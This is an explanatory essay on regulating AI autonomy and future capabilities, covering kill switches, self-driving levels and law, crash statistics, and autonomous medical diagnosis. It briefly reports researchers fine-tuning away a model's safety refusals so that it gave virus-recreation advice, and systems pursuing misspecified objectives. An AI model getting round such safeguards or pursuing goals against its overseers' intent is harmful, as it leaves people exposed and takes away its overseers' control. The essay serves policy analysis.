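# Regulating AI for future capabilities and for the autonomy designed into it

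## What it means to regulate future capabilities and design choices

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards and official guidance that govern how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) identifies the European Union's 2018 data protection law as perhaps the first example, because it gave people a right to information about decisions that computers make on things like credit or benefits. The EU introduced the first major law specifically on AI in 2021. By the middle of 2025, US state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills.

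Most rules on technology respond to harm that has already happened. An anticipatory rule covers a capability or harm that has not yet appeared. A design requirement governs how a company builds a system, regardless of what the buyer later does with it. The two often go together, but a rule can be one without the other. Governments made seat belts compulsory after many people had died in cars, so the seat-belt rule is a design requirement but not anticipatory. A ban on a use that nobody has tried yet would be anticipatory without being a design requirement.

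### Rules on use, outcomes and design

If a town forbade residents to run robot lawnmowers at night, it would be regulating use. If a court made the manufacturer pay when a mower cut a child's foot, it would be regulating outcomes. A safety law would regulate design if it banned the sale of any mower whose blades keep turning when a person lifts it off the ground.

All three kinds of regulation have been adopted or proposed for AI. Chesterman's *From Ethics to Law* (2023) describes San Francisco's 2019 ban on police use of facial recognition (use), the shift of liability for driverless-car crashes from driver to manufacturer (outcome), and calls for a compulsory "kill switch" in advanced systems (design).

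In practice, use rules, outcome rules and design rules differ in whom they bind and when. A use rule binds thousands or millions of users, each at the moment of use. An outcome rule applies after an injury, though the threat of a lawsuit may make a company careful beforehand. A design rule binds the maker before the first sale, so inspectors have far fewer people to watch. But it takes the feature away from careful users as well as careless ones.

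### Capability, agency and autonomy

People tend to conflate three properties when they call AI "powerful," but a rule can limit any one of them without limiting the other two.

*Capability* is what a system can do given the means and permission. *Agency* is the range of actions it can carry out, which depends largely on its tools and access. *Autonomy* is how far its designers intended it to operate without human involvement. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016), one of the first law articles to consider which public bodies should regulate AI, similarly defines autonomy as the ability to operate free from human direction, monitoring and control.

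The distinction is clearest in an AI agent, which is software that uses one or more AI models to plan and take actions toward a user's goal. Suppose a firm leaves an agent running all year with nobody watching, and the agent's only tool is a calculator. It has extremely high autonomy, but it can only do arithmetic. Now suppose another agent has access to the firm's email, bank account and servers, but stops for a person's approval before every step. It has high agency and low autonomy. Both agents could use the same model, with the same capability.

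Regulators need different tools for each of the three properties. A firm can cut off an agent's access to the bank account in minutes, without understanding anything about the model, and can add an approval step almost as easily. Capability is harder to control because it emerges from training, and the developer may not know everything the model can do. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained as a language model and which turned out to play chess well. A limit on capability may therefore have to cover abilities that nobody has measured yet.

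### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in controlling new technology. While a technology is new and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

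Chesterman illustrates the trap with a British Royal Commission that studied the risks of motor cars in 1906 and thought the chief danger was the dust they threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of all energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and any attempt to reduce them meets economic and political resistance. But the example also weakens the case for early regulation, because the commissioners did look ahead and still picked the wrong risk. A strict law on dust would have done little for the climate.

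Collingridge's remedies for his dilemma mostly aim to keep decisions correctable rather than to improve forecasts. They include holding several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that many writers cite the dilemma without engaging with these remedies. Chesterman grants that keeping decisions correctable is hard, since it can mean acting too late. But he counts the kill switch among these remedies, and thinks it should become mandatory if the path to general AI (a system able to do any intellectual task that a person can) becomes clearer.

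Two kinds of design rule need very different amounts of foresight. Requiring that people be able to stop a system requires predicting only that something may go wrong, whereas banning a particular future ability requires a strong forecast of what that ability will do.

### The case for acting early

Some harms cannot be undone. Scherer points to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and very quickly shook the stock market. Such programs can act too fast for a person to step in. Stock trades can at least be reversed in theory, but Scherer doubted that AI's mistakes would remain reversible as the technology spread to other industries. International environmental law already has a principle for such cases. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Arbel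 and colleagues apply the same precaution to AI. They want governments to regulate it as a technology, starting at the research stage, and not only in its separate applications. Other researchers made a similar argument in 2023 for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

Liability after the event may also leave the victim uncompensated. If a system keeps learning after it leaves its maker, its behaviour depends partly on what it encounters, so a court might find the harm too unforeseeable to hold anyone liable. Scherer adds that designers often want a system to surprise them. He cites C-Path, a cancer pathology program that found, against prevailing medical opinion, that the tissue around breast tumours was a better guide to prognosis than the cancer cells. The program was useful because it could reach a conclusion its makers had not expected. The makers of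 such a system intend it to be unpredictable, even if they do not foresee the particular act that causes harm.

Law is also slow to change. A US federal agency that wants a new rule must prepare a regulatory analysis, win approval from a White House office and invite public comment. The rule may arrive after the product has caused harm or become obsolete. Meanwhile, companies' choices become harder to reverse. Chesterman, in *We, the Robots?*, recalls that Facebook built its business on personal data while data protection law was in its infancy, and that Uber grew before there were rules to protect its workers. By the time regulators stepped in, both businesses were large and depended on the practices to be regulated.

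### The case against, and the replies

Forecasts about AI have a poor record, and experts disagree. Hadfield notes that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, think governments should act at once against existential risks from AI, while Yann LeCun, the third, thinks the worry ridiculous. Rules can also be designed for older technology. The European Commission modelled its 2021 AI proposal on product safety law and sorted systems by use. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, lawmakers had to add requirements for general-purpose systems late in the process. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American think tank AEI, argues that current AI rules in general grew out of an older "big data" kind of AI and suit language models badly.

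Regulators acting early do best to choose measures that do not depend on a good forecast. Hadfield proposes a register in which developers of the most advanced models would tell the government, in confidence, how large each model is, what data and tests they used, and what risks they know of. They would not have to meet any standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, so the government could block its commercial use by suspending its entry. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* opposes broad restriction and favours small-scale trials over a pause, so that harms show up while people can still contain them.

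A more serious objection is that regulation could sacrifice AI's benefits. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Etzioni and Etzioni list benefits that general restrictions on AI development would put at risk: cancer detection, fewer aircraft collisions, and faster searches after disasters. In one experiment, a robot stitched a cut intestine better than human surgeons did, though the surgeons stepped in to assist it in 40% of the trials. Research can also move abroad. Chesterman recalls that when the United States limited stem cell research in 2001, American scientists fell behind those of other countries. He also reports the standard criticism that strong precaution defeats itself because precautions do harm too.

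Arbel and colleagues reply that without guardrails the benefits may never materialise, or may go to a few people while everyone else bears the risk. This is also a forecast, and it is no more certain than the ones it answers. Scherer makes a stronger argument, which is that a court hearing a case after an accident sees the injury but very little evidence of the technology's wider benefits, so it tends to give the risks too much weight. Leaving everything to liability can therefore stunt a useful technology too.

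Etzioni and Etzioni also argue that machines have no goals of their own, so greater intelligence does not make them autonomous. In Scherer's account, people can lose control even of a system that has no goals of its own, because designers state an objective imperfectly and the system pursues it as stated rather than as intended. Etzioni and Etzioni themselves give a mild example, in which a driverless car that learns from the traffic around it might learn to break the speed limit.

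Early rules may also protect incumbents. A large company can spread the cost of compliance over many sales, which a start-up cannot do, and companies already in the market are best placed to advise on the drafting. This is a good reason to keep early duties light but a weaker reason to delay regulation, because Facebook and Uber were once newcomers and the lack of rules helped turn them into incumbents.

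Some of this disagreement is more about how broadly to regulate AI than when. Etzioni and Etzioni reject rules for AI in general but consider a pause on autonomous weapons sensible, and AEI prefers rules for specific applications. Their position was easier to defend when each system did one job. Hadfield compares a general-purpose model to electricity, which governments regulate both at the source and in appliances. If thousands of products are built on one model, rules for each product will leave the model itself unregulated.

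### Why a limit on autonomy is hard to set

Etzioni and Etzioni observe that treaties against chemical weapons or landmines cover things that are fairly easy to tell apart from everything else. Autonomy is harder to single out because all software that uses algorithms has some of it. Etzioni and Etzioni sort weapons by whether a person must command each strike, can override the machine, or has no part, and researchers have since proposed a five-level scale for AI agents. Any such scale combines several dimensions into one. On Scherer's definition, a person may direct a system, monitor it or control it, and can do one without the others. For example, an operator can watch every move of a trading program and still be far too slow to stop it. It also matters how long a system runs between checks and how many of its steps a person sees.

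The risk posed by a given level of autonomy depends on how the system is used. A chess program chooses every move on its own and endangers nobody, but a system with the same independence could cause harm if it drove a car or moved money. A single permitted level for all AI would therefore be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

Autonomy and the safeguards around it can also change after the sale. A system may learn, as Scherer describes, or a user may give it new tools and switch off the approval step. Arbel and colleagues describe the removal of a different safeguard. Meta had trained a language model, at an estimated cost of $5 million, to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers at MIT removed the refusals with about $200 of further training, and the model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that advice is far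 from a weapon. But an inspector who had examined the original model would have approved a safeguard that its next owner could remove at little cost.

Finally, a legal limit on autonomy can fail to limit it in practice. Suppose a law requires a person to make the final decision, but a machine has already scanned the scene, chosen the target and proposed the attack. Chesterman warns that the human decision may then be artificial because of automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever default the machine offers. He would keep the requirement and make sure the person knows they will answer for the result. That helps with inattention but does less for someone who cannot understand the system or has half a second to react. Useful human oversight requires the ability to understand, correct or stop a system in time, and a record of approvals is poor evidence of that ability. Etzioni and Etzioni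 would assign the supervision to other AI programs, which they call "AI Guardians", but they admit that this leaves open who would supervise those programs.

### Four questions for any such rule

These difficulties suggest four questions to put to any rule on future capabilities or on autonomy:

1. Which capability or harm does the rule anticipate?
2. Which design feature does it limit?
3. How do the rule-makers set the acceptable level, meaning the degree of autonomy or risk that they permit and the test by which they judge it?
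4. Who checks?

Scherer anticipates a loss of human control over AI systems, including losses that follow from a deliberate design choice. His proposal addresses a system's range of activities and how far humans can control it. A legislature would set the principles and a specialist agency would write the standards, so the acceptable level would remain open until the agency decided it. The agency would also certify systems. Certification would be formally voluntary, but the liability rules would strongly encourage it. Makers and operators of certified systems would face limited liability, while those of uncertified systems would be liable for the harm their systems cause even if they had taken every care.

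## Self-driving vehicles: levels of automation and proof of safety

In 2014 the engineering body SAE International first published J3016, a scale of autonomy for cars. Its six levels differ in who drives, who watches the road and who takes over when something goes wrong. Britain has since written a similar distinction into law, and researchers have used the scale as a model for levels of AI agents.

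### The six SAE levels

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Person | Person | Person |
| 1: driver assistance | Person and system share the work | Person | Person |
| 2: partial automation | System | Person | Person |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System |
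| 5: full automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

A car with adaptive cruise control is at Level 1, because the system manages the speed while the driver steers. At Level 2 the system does both, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) works this way. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out that the system's safety therefore depends on both the software and the driver's ability to monitor and intervene. From Level 3 upward the person may look away from the road. At Level 4 the car needs no human backup, so it can travel empty or carry people who cannot drive.

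Levels 1 to 4 normally apply only within an operational design domain, meaning the conditions the makers designed the system for. These can include particular streets, speeds, weather and times of day. Level 5 has no such limits. If heavy snow takes a Level 4 taxi outside its domain, the taxi has to reach a safe state by itself, for example by pulling over.

Manufacturers assign a car's level of automation according to what they designed the system to do, so the level describes autonomy and indicates very little about what the car can do or how well it drives. A driverless shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace is at Level 4, while a car that handles a motorway but needs a driver ready to take over is at Level 3. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source Level 4 system, Autoware.Universe,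 in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver.

### Why Level 3 is disputed

At Level 3 a person may stop paying attention but must be ready to drive again at short notice. Someone who has spent half an hour reading has to look up, work out what the traffic is doing and act. Google ran into this problem in 2013, when it let employees use cars that drove themselves on highways and filmed the employees inside. Some put on make-up or played with their phones, and at least one fell asleep. John Krafcik, who ran Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, told reporters in 2017 that Google gave up the feature soon afterwards and worked only on cars that need no human backup.

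There is a reasonable case for Level 3 in narrow conditions. UN Regulation 157, a 2020 rule on automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop itself. In a traffic jam at 20 km/h, the car covers about 56 metres in that time. Level 3 is also less demanding for drivers than Level 2, which requires them to stay alert every second while having almost nothing to do. But regulators later raised the rule's speed limit to 130 km/h, and at that speed the car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. A car that stops in a motorway lane because its driver didn't respond endangers everyone behind it. The main question is whether a designer may rely on a resting person as part of the safety system.

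The answer also affects who is to blame for a crash. A Level 3 driver might not be responsible for the car's driving at one moment and be fully responsible a few seconds later, so the law has to define exactly when responsibility shifts.

### The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, before anyone in Britain could buy a car that the law treated as self-driving. It starts with a "self-driving test", which the law firm Lewis Silkin summarises in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). To pass, a vehicle must have a feature that its maker intended to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to stepping in immediately. A Level 2 car therefore fails the test however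 well it drives, because it is designed to rely on a person monitoring it.

If a vehicle passes, the Secretary of State can authorise it. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. A person who sits where they could take control, but is not driving, is the "user-in-charge". According to Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation*, drivers are not responsible while the car is in self-driving mode. If the car runs a red light, for example, the authorised entity is responsible. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as insuring the car and staying fit to drive, and must respond to a valid request to take over before the time allowed runs out.

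Some vehicles, including some taxis, will drive themselves for the whole journey and need no user-in-charge, so passengers will have no part in the driving. These vehicles have a separate licensed operator. According to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the operator keeps the vehicle roadworthy and responds to incidents such as breakdowns.

Section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the Secretary of State to write principles for judging whether a self-driving vehicle drives safely enough. The principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". They must also aim to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without self-driving vehicles, as 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out. Neither aim includes a crash rate. The Secretary of State must consider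 the principles but makes the final judgement on whether a vehicle is acceptably safe.

Most of this has not yet been implemented. The government consulted on ten draft principles from 17 June to 9 September 2026, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 driverless but not directionless* (Bourne, 2026). The full framework is due in late 2027, according to a minister's letter summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). The principles will also guide a yearly evaluation of how authorised fleets perform. But the consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles*, says that other parts of the framework will deal with the handover of control to a user-in-charge, so the principles will not settle the most disputed part of Level 3.

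Checking continues after authorisation. Companies must disclose safety data while their vehicles are in use, and Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on safety* notes that they face criminal penalties if they don't. These data matter because regulators will have very little evidence about the rarest and worst crashes when they decide whether to authorise a new car.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe

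In 2016 the research organisation RAND published a calculation of how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, began with the easiest case, a fleet that never has a failure. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. If a car with death rate F would manage a clean record that long only 5% of the time, the record lets its maker claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F. For a confidence level C, the distance is

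n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F), or very nearly −ln(1 − C) / F.

In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven, so F is 0.0000000109. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, and dividing it by F gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles under the version of the formula that allows for failures.

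Even a perfect run of 275 million miles would show only that the cars are probably no deadlier than people. Showing that they are 20% safer takes far longer, because the test has to tell two small numbers apart. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would produce about 3.0 deaths on average and the safer cars about 2.4. Chance alone easily produces a bigger difference than that. Kalra and Paddock use this formula:

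n = A × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − A))²

H is the human death rate per mile and A is the cars' lower rate. The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The formula gives about 11.3 billion miles. Over that distance, the expected totals are 124 deaths with human drivers and 99 with the cars, a gap of 25, while chance typically moves the cars' total by about 10 in either direction. If the testers accept a 50% chance of missing the improvement, 5 billion miles are enough. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates.

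Less serious outcomes are easier to test because they happen more often. Showing a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles of driving for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Evidence on injuries can therefore become convincing long before evidence on deaths does.

The human benchmark also changes over time. American traffic deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars improved. Since 2014 the fatal crash rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At 1.4, a fleet would need only about 214 million failure-free miles to show that it matches human drivers. A rule that only requires cars to match them therefore becomes easier to meet when human driving gets worse.

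### The UN rules and other kinds of evidence

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. They recommended simulation, scenario tests, pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. The first global rules for fully driverless systems follow much of this advice. The vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

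There are two texts because countries belong to two different UN agreements. One is a UN Regulation, which the drafters numbered 185, for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals, including the UK and Japan. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The Global Technical Regulation isn't binding in a country until that country brings it into its own law.

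The central requirement is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with requiring every car to reach a single performance figure. A maker might claim that its car stops for pedestrians at night and support the claim with simulations, track tests and drives on real roads. The maker must also have an internal system for managing safety and keep monitoring and reporting after the cars are on the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

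A safety case can cover rare dangers that a fleet might not encounter in a hundred million miles. But the company writes its own safety case, and someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is unreasonable. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA welcomes the UN rules but calls them the start of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology. Independent tests would help. Liu and colleagues propose a dedicated third-party testing programme, and their trial of Autoware found several previously unknown unsafe situations.

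### What the crash data show

The best evidence on a working fleet comes from Waymo, which runs Level 4 taxis in American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel through January 2025. The peer-reviewed version, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compares these miles with human driving in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. It takes the human figures from police crash reports and state mileage data, and the Waymo figures from federally required crash reports and the company's published mileage.

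*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with a reported injury were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those in which an airbag deployed were 91% less frequent. Single-vehicle injury crashes were also significantly less frequent, as were injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the reductions as 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists and motorcyclists. None of the eleven crash types showed a significant increase. The paper did not test for a difference in deaths because it tested only outcomes for which the mileage was sufficient.

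That research came from Waymo. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published an independent comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

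Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag, and the average human rate would produce two or three crashes over that distance.

The study has other, more important limits. The researchers had to judge which of Waymo's minor incidents an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, because companies must file reports on bumps that most people would ignore. Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the study period and kept mostly to slower streets. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human crashes. The study therefore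 cannot show how the cars would do on a fast rural road. It also does not cover other companies, which do not have to publish their mileage.

Driverless cars can crash with nobody inside to hurt, which lowers their injury figures. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that, among crashes above a minimum severity, 28% of those with driverless cars involved an injury, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. But over half of the driverless cars were empty, and among the occupied ones the share with an injury was 44%. Empty cars explained about 42% of the gap in severity. They have less effect on a count of all police-reportable crashes, so IIHS's 68% is probably more reliable than a figure for the reduction in injuries.

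Jang also found a problem with relying on companies' own accounts. He used a language model to classify crashes from the written descriptions that operators file. In 26 cases the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang attributes this to how operators frame the descriptions. A regulator who reads them without checking the contact data could make the same mistake.

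The mileage has since grown fivefold. By Waymo's own figures, published in September 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles by the end of June, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. The total is close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND assumed no deaths and used the death rate for all American roads. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, in a fatal crash. The Waymo did not cause the death, but the human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault.

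### How Cruise lost its permits

One crash can matter more to a regulator than millions of safe miles. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

A Level 4 car should normally pull over when something goes wrong. The software had detected a collision but not that a person was under the car, so it pulled over, and this safety manoeuvre made her injuries worse. Human drivers might also have failed to see her, but most would have stopped and got out to look.

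On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, mainly because it found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said that Cruise's staff had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In November Cruise recalled its driverless fleet to change how the cars respond after a collision.

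The department did not need to show that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers, which would have been hard. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes with Cruise vehicles between 2021 and 2024 but could not calculate a rate, because it had mileage only for Waymo. The power to suspend a permit makes up for some of the uncertainty at approval, provided the company tells the regulator what happened.

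### What "as safe as a human" leaves open

Comparison with human performance has since also come up for software agents in UK financial services. But even for cars, where people have counted crashes for a century, it is unclear which human drivers to use for the comparison. The British standard refers to careful and competent drivers, while the crash studies use the average driver, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

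The difference could be large. According to figures Kalra and Paddock cite, alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States. Removing those deaths would lower the human fatality rate from 1.09 to about 0.64 per 100 million miles and raise the failure-free distance from 275 million miles to about 466 million. This estimate is rough, because alcohol did not cause all of those crashes and a proper calculation would also remove the miles the drinkers drove. In the IIHS data, Waymo's advantage would disappear against a driver who crashes about a third as often as average, and some careful drivers may be that good. Police do not sort crash statistics by how careful the driver usually is, so a regulator cannot look up the rate that the British standard implies.

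Comparisons with human drivers may also depend on which cars the humans drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insurance, describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for drivers in general and 90% less frequent than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids. Giving the human drivers better equipment therefore made little difference in that study, though it still compared Waymo with ordinary drivers of those cars.

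An average can also hide a new kind of failure. A human driver who misjudges a junction affects only one car, but when software misjudges it, every car in the fleet running the same version may do the same. Self-driving cars could cause far fewer deaths than human drivers overall and still occasionally do something no competent driver would do, as Cruise's did. A limit on average risk would permit this, while a rule against any such failure might keep a much safer fleet off the road. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road-safety offices, complains that people have expected automated cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. This is a good reason not to require perfection for a permit, but a weaker reason to leave a known fault in place once engineers can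 fix it.

Lastly, the harm that remains may fall on different people. Suppose a fleet halved deaths among car occupants but slightly increased deaths among cyclists. Britain's roads could be safer in total, as section 2 of the Act requires, while cyclists were worse off. According to a briefing by the transport safety group PACTS (2024), government notes accompanying the bill promised a principle on equality and fairness to prevent such outcomes for vulnerable road users. Waymo's own figures show no sign of such a shift so far. It reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. But those results come from particular American cities, and a regulator in London would need to check them on London's streets.

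Compensation can cover only part of the remaining harm. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then try to recover the cost from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. An injured cyclist would not have to prove the software was defective to be compensated.

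## Medical AI: autonomous diagnosis and changes approved in advance

Regulators can set a numerical standard for a diagnosis more easily than for driving, because doctors can check the diagnosis against the patient's actual condition. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices and some medical software, let a system called IDx-DR diagnose an eye disease without a clinician reading the image. The agency now also has a procedure for approving changes to such software in advance. In 2026 Utah began a bolder experiment, in which an AI system is supposed to renew prescriptions with less and less review by doctors.

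### IDx-DR and its trial

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*) allows the examination to be done at the family doctor's office. A staff member photographs both eyes, and within seconds the software reports whether it has detected "more than mild" disease. If it has, the patient goes to an eye specialist.

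The system's autonomy is narrow. No physician reviews the images at the point of care, but *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the system as a way to find people who need a specialist, not as a source of final diagnoses. The FDA authorised it only for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which is unusual.

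The main evidence came from a trial reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The manufacturer funded the trial, and the FDA advised on its design. It enrolled 900 people at ten primary care practices in 2017. The staff who photographed their eyes had never done this before and received four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes, and three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded those images without seeing the software's answers. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial and denied the company access to it until the end.

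The researchers had complete results for 819 people. The experts found more-than-mild disease in 198 of them, and the software detected 173 of those. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621.

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The published figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model that adjusts the specificity because the researchers recruited extra high-risk patients partway through the study.

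Before the trial, the researchers set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Both results exceeded these targets, but the formal statistical test only required the researchers to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be slightly under 85%. The interval for specificity was 88.3% to 92.7%, well above its target.

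### What the percentages mean for 1,000 patients

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people with diabetes and 200 of them (20%) have more than mild retinopathy. That is close to the share among participants whom the researchers had not recruited for their high risk (97 out of 500). At the published rates, the software finds 174 of the 200 and misses 26. It clears 726 of the other 800 and refers 74 unnecessarily.

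| Standard | Sensitivity / specificity | Missed | Referred needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial result | 87.2% / 90.7% | 26 | 74 |
| Target | 85% / 82.5% | 30 | 140 |
| Rates the trial had to rule out | 75% / 77.5% | 50 | 180 |

This assumes every photograph is usable. In the trial, about 4% of patients got no answer because their images were still too poor after repeated attempts.

The share of referrals that are correct also depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. At 20% prevalence, about seven in ten of the people referred have the disease. At 5%, the same software would find 44 of the 50 cases among 1,000 patients and wrongly refer 88 people, so only one referral in three would be correct.

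Missing a case usually does more harm than referring a patient unnecessarily, but the software's misses were mostly milder cases. It caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, though it missed three of the 19 people whose separate scan showed swelling at the centre of the retina. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had a sensitivity of 33%, 34% or 73% against the same kind of expert grading. A rule requiring the software to be "as good as a specialist" might have been weaker than the 85% target. Many of the clinic's patients would also have had no examination without the software.

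The trial could be far smaller than a road test for fatal crashes because the disease is common. It provides much less evidence about rare conditions. IDx-DR checks for only one disease, while a person examining the eye might notice another. Eleven participants had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software didn't flag six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had some form of glaucoma. A patient who hears that the test found nothing could easily assume that their eyes are healthy.

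Later manufacturers have tested for the same disease in the same kind of patient. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients. Most of these researchers work for the system's maker, so independent checks after approval would be valuable here too. Once no clinician reads the images, clinics also lose the routine feedback that would show when the software is wrong.

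### Approving a change before it exists

The trial tested one locked version of IDx-DR. Developers want to improve such software, but a significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new application to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan removes that step for changes the agency has approved in advance. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers these plans particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve (*FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024).

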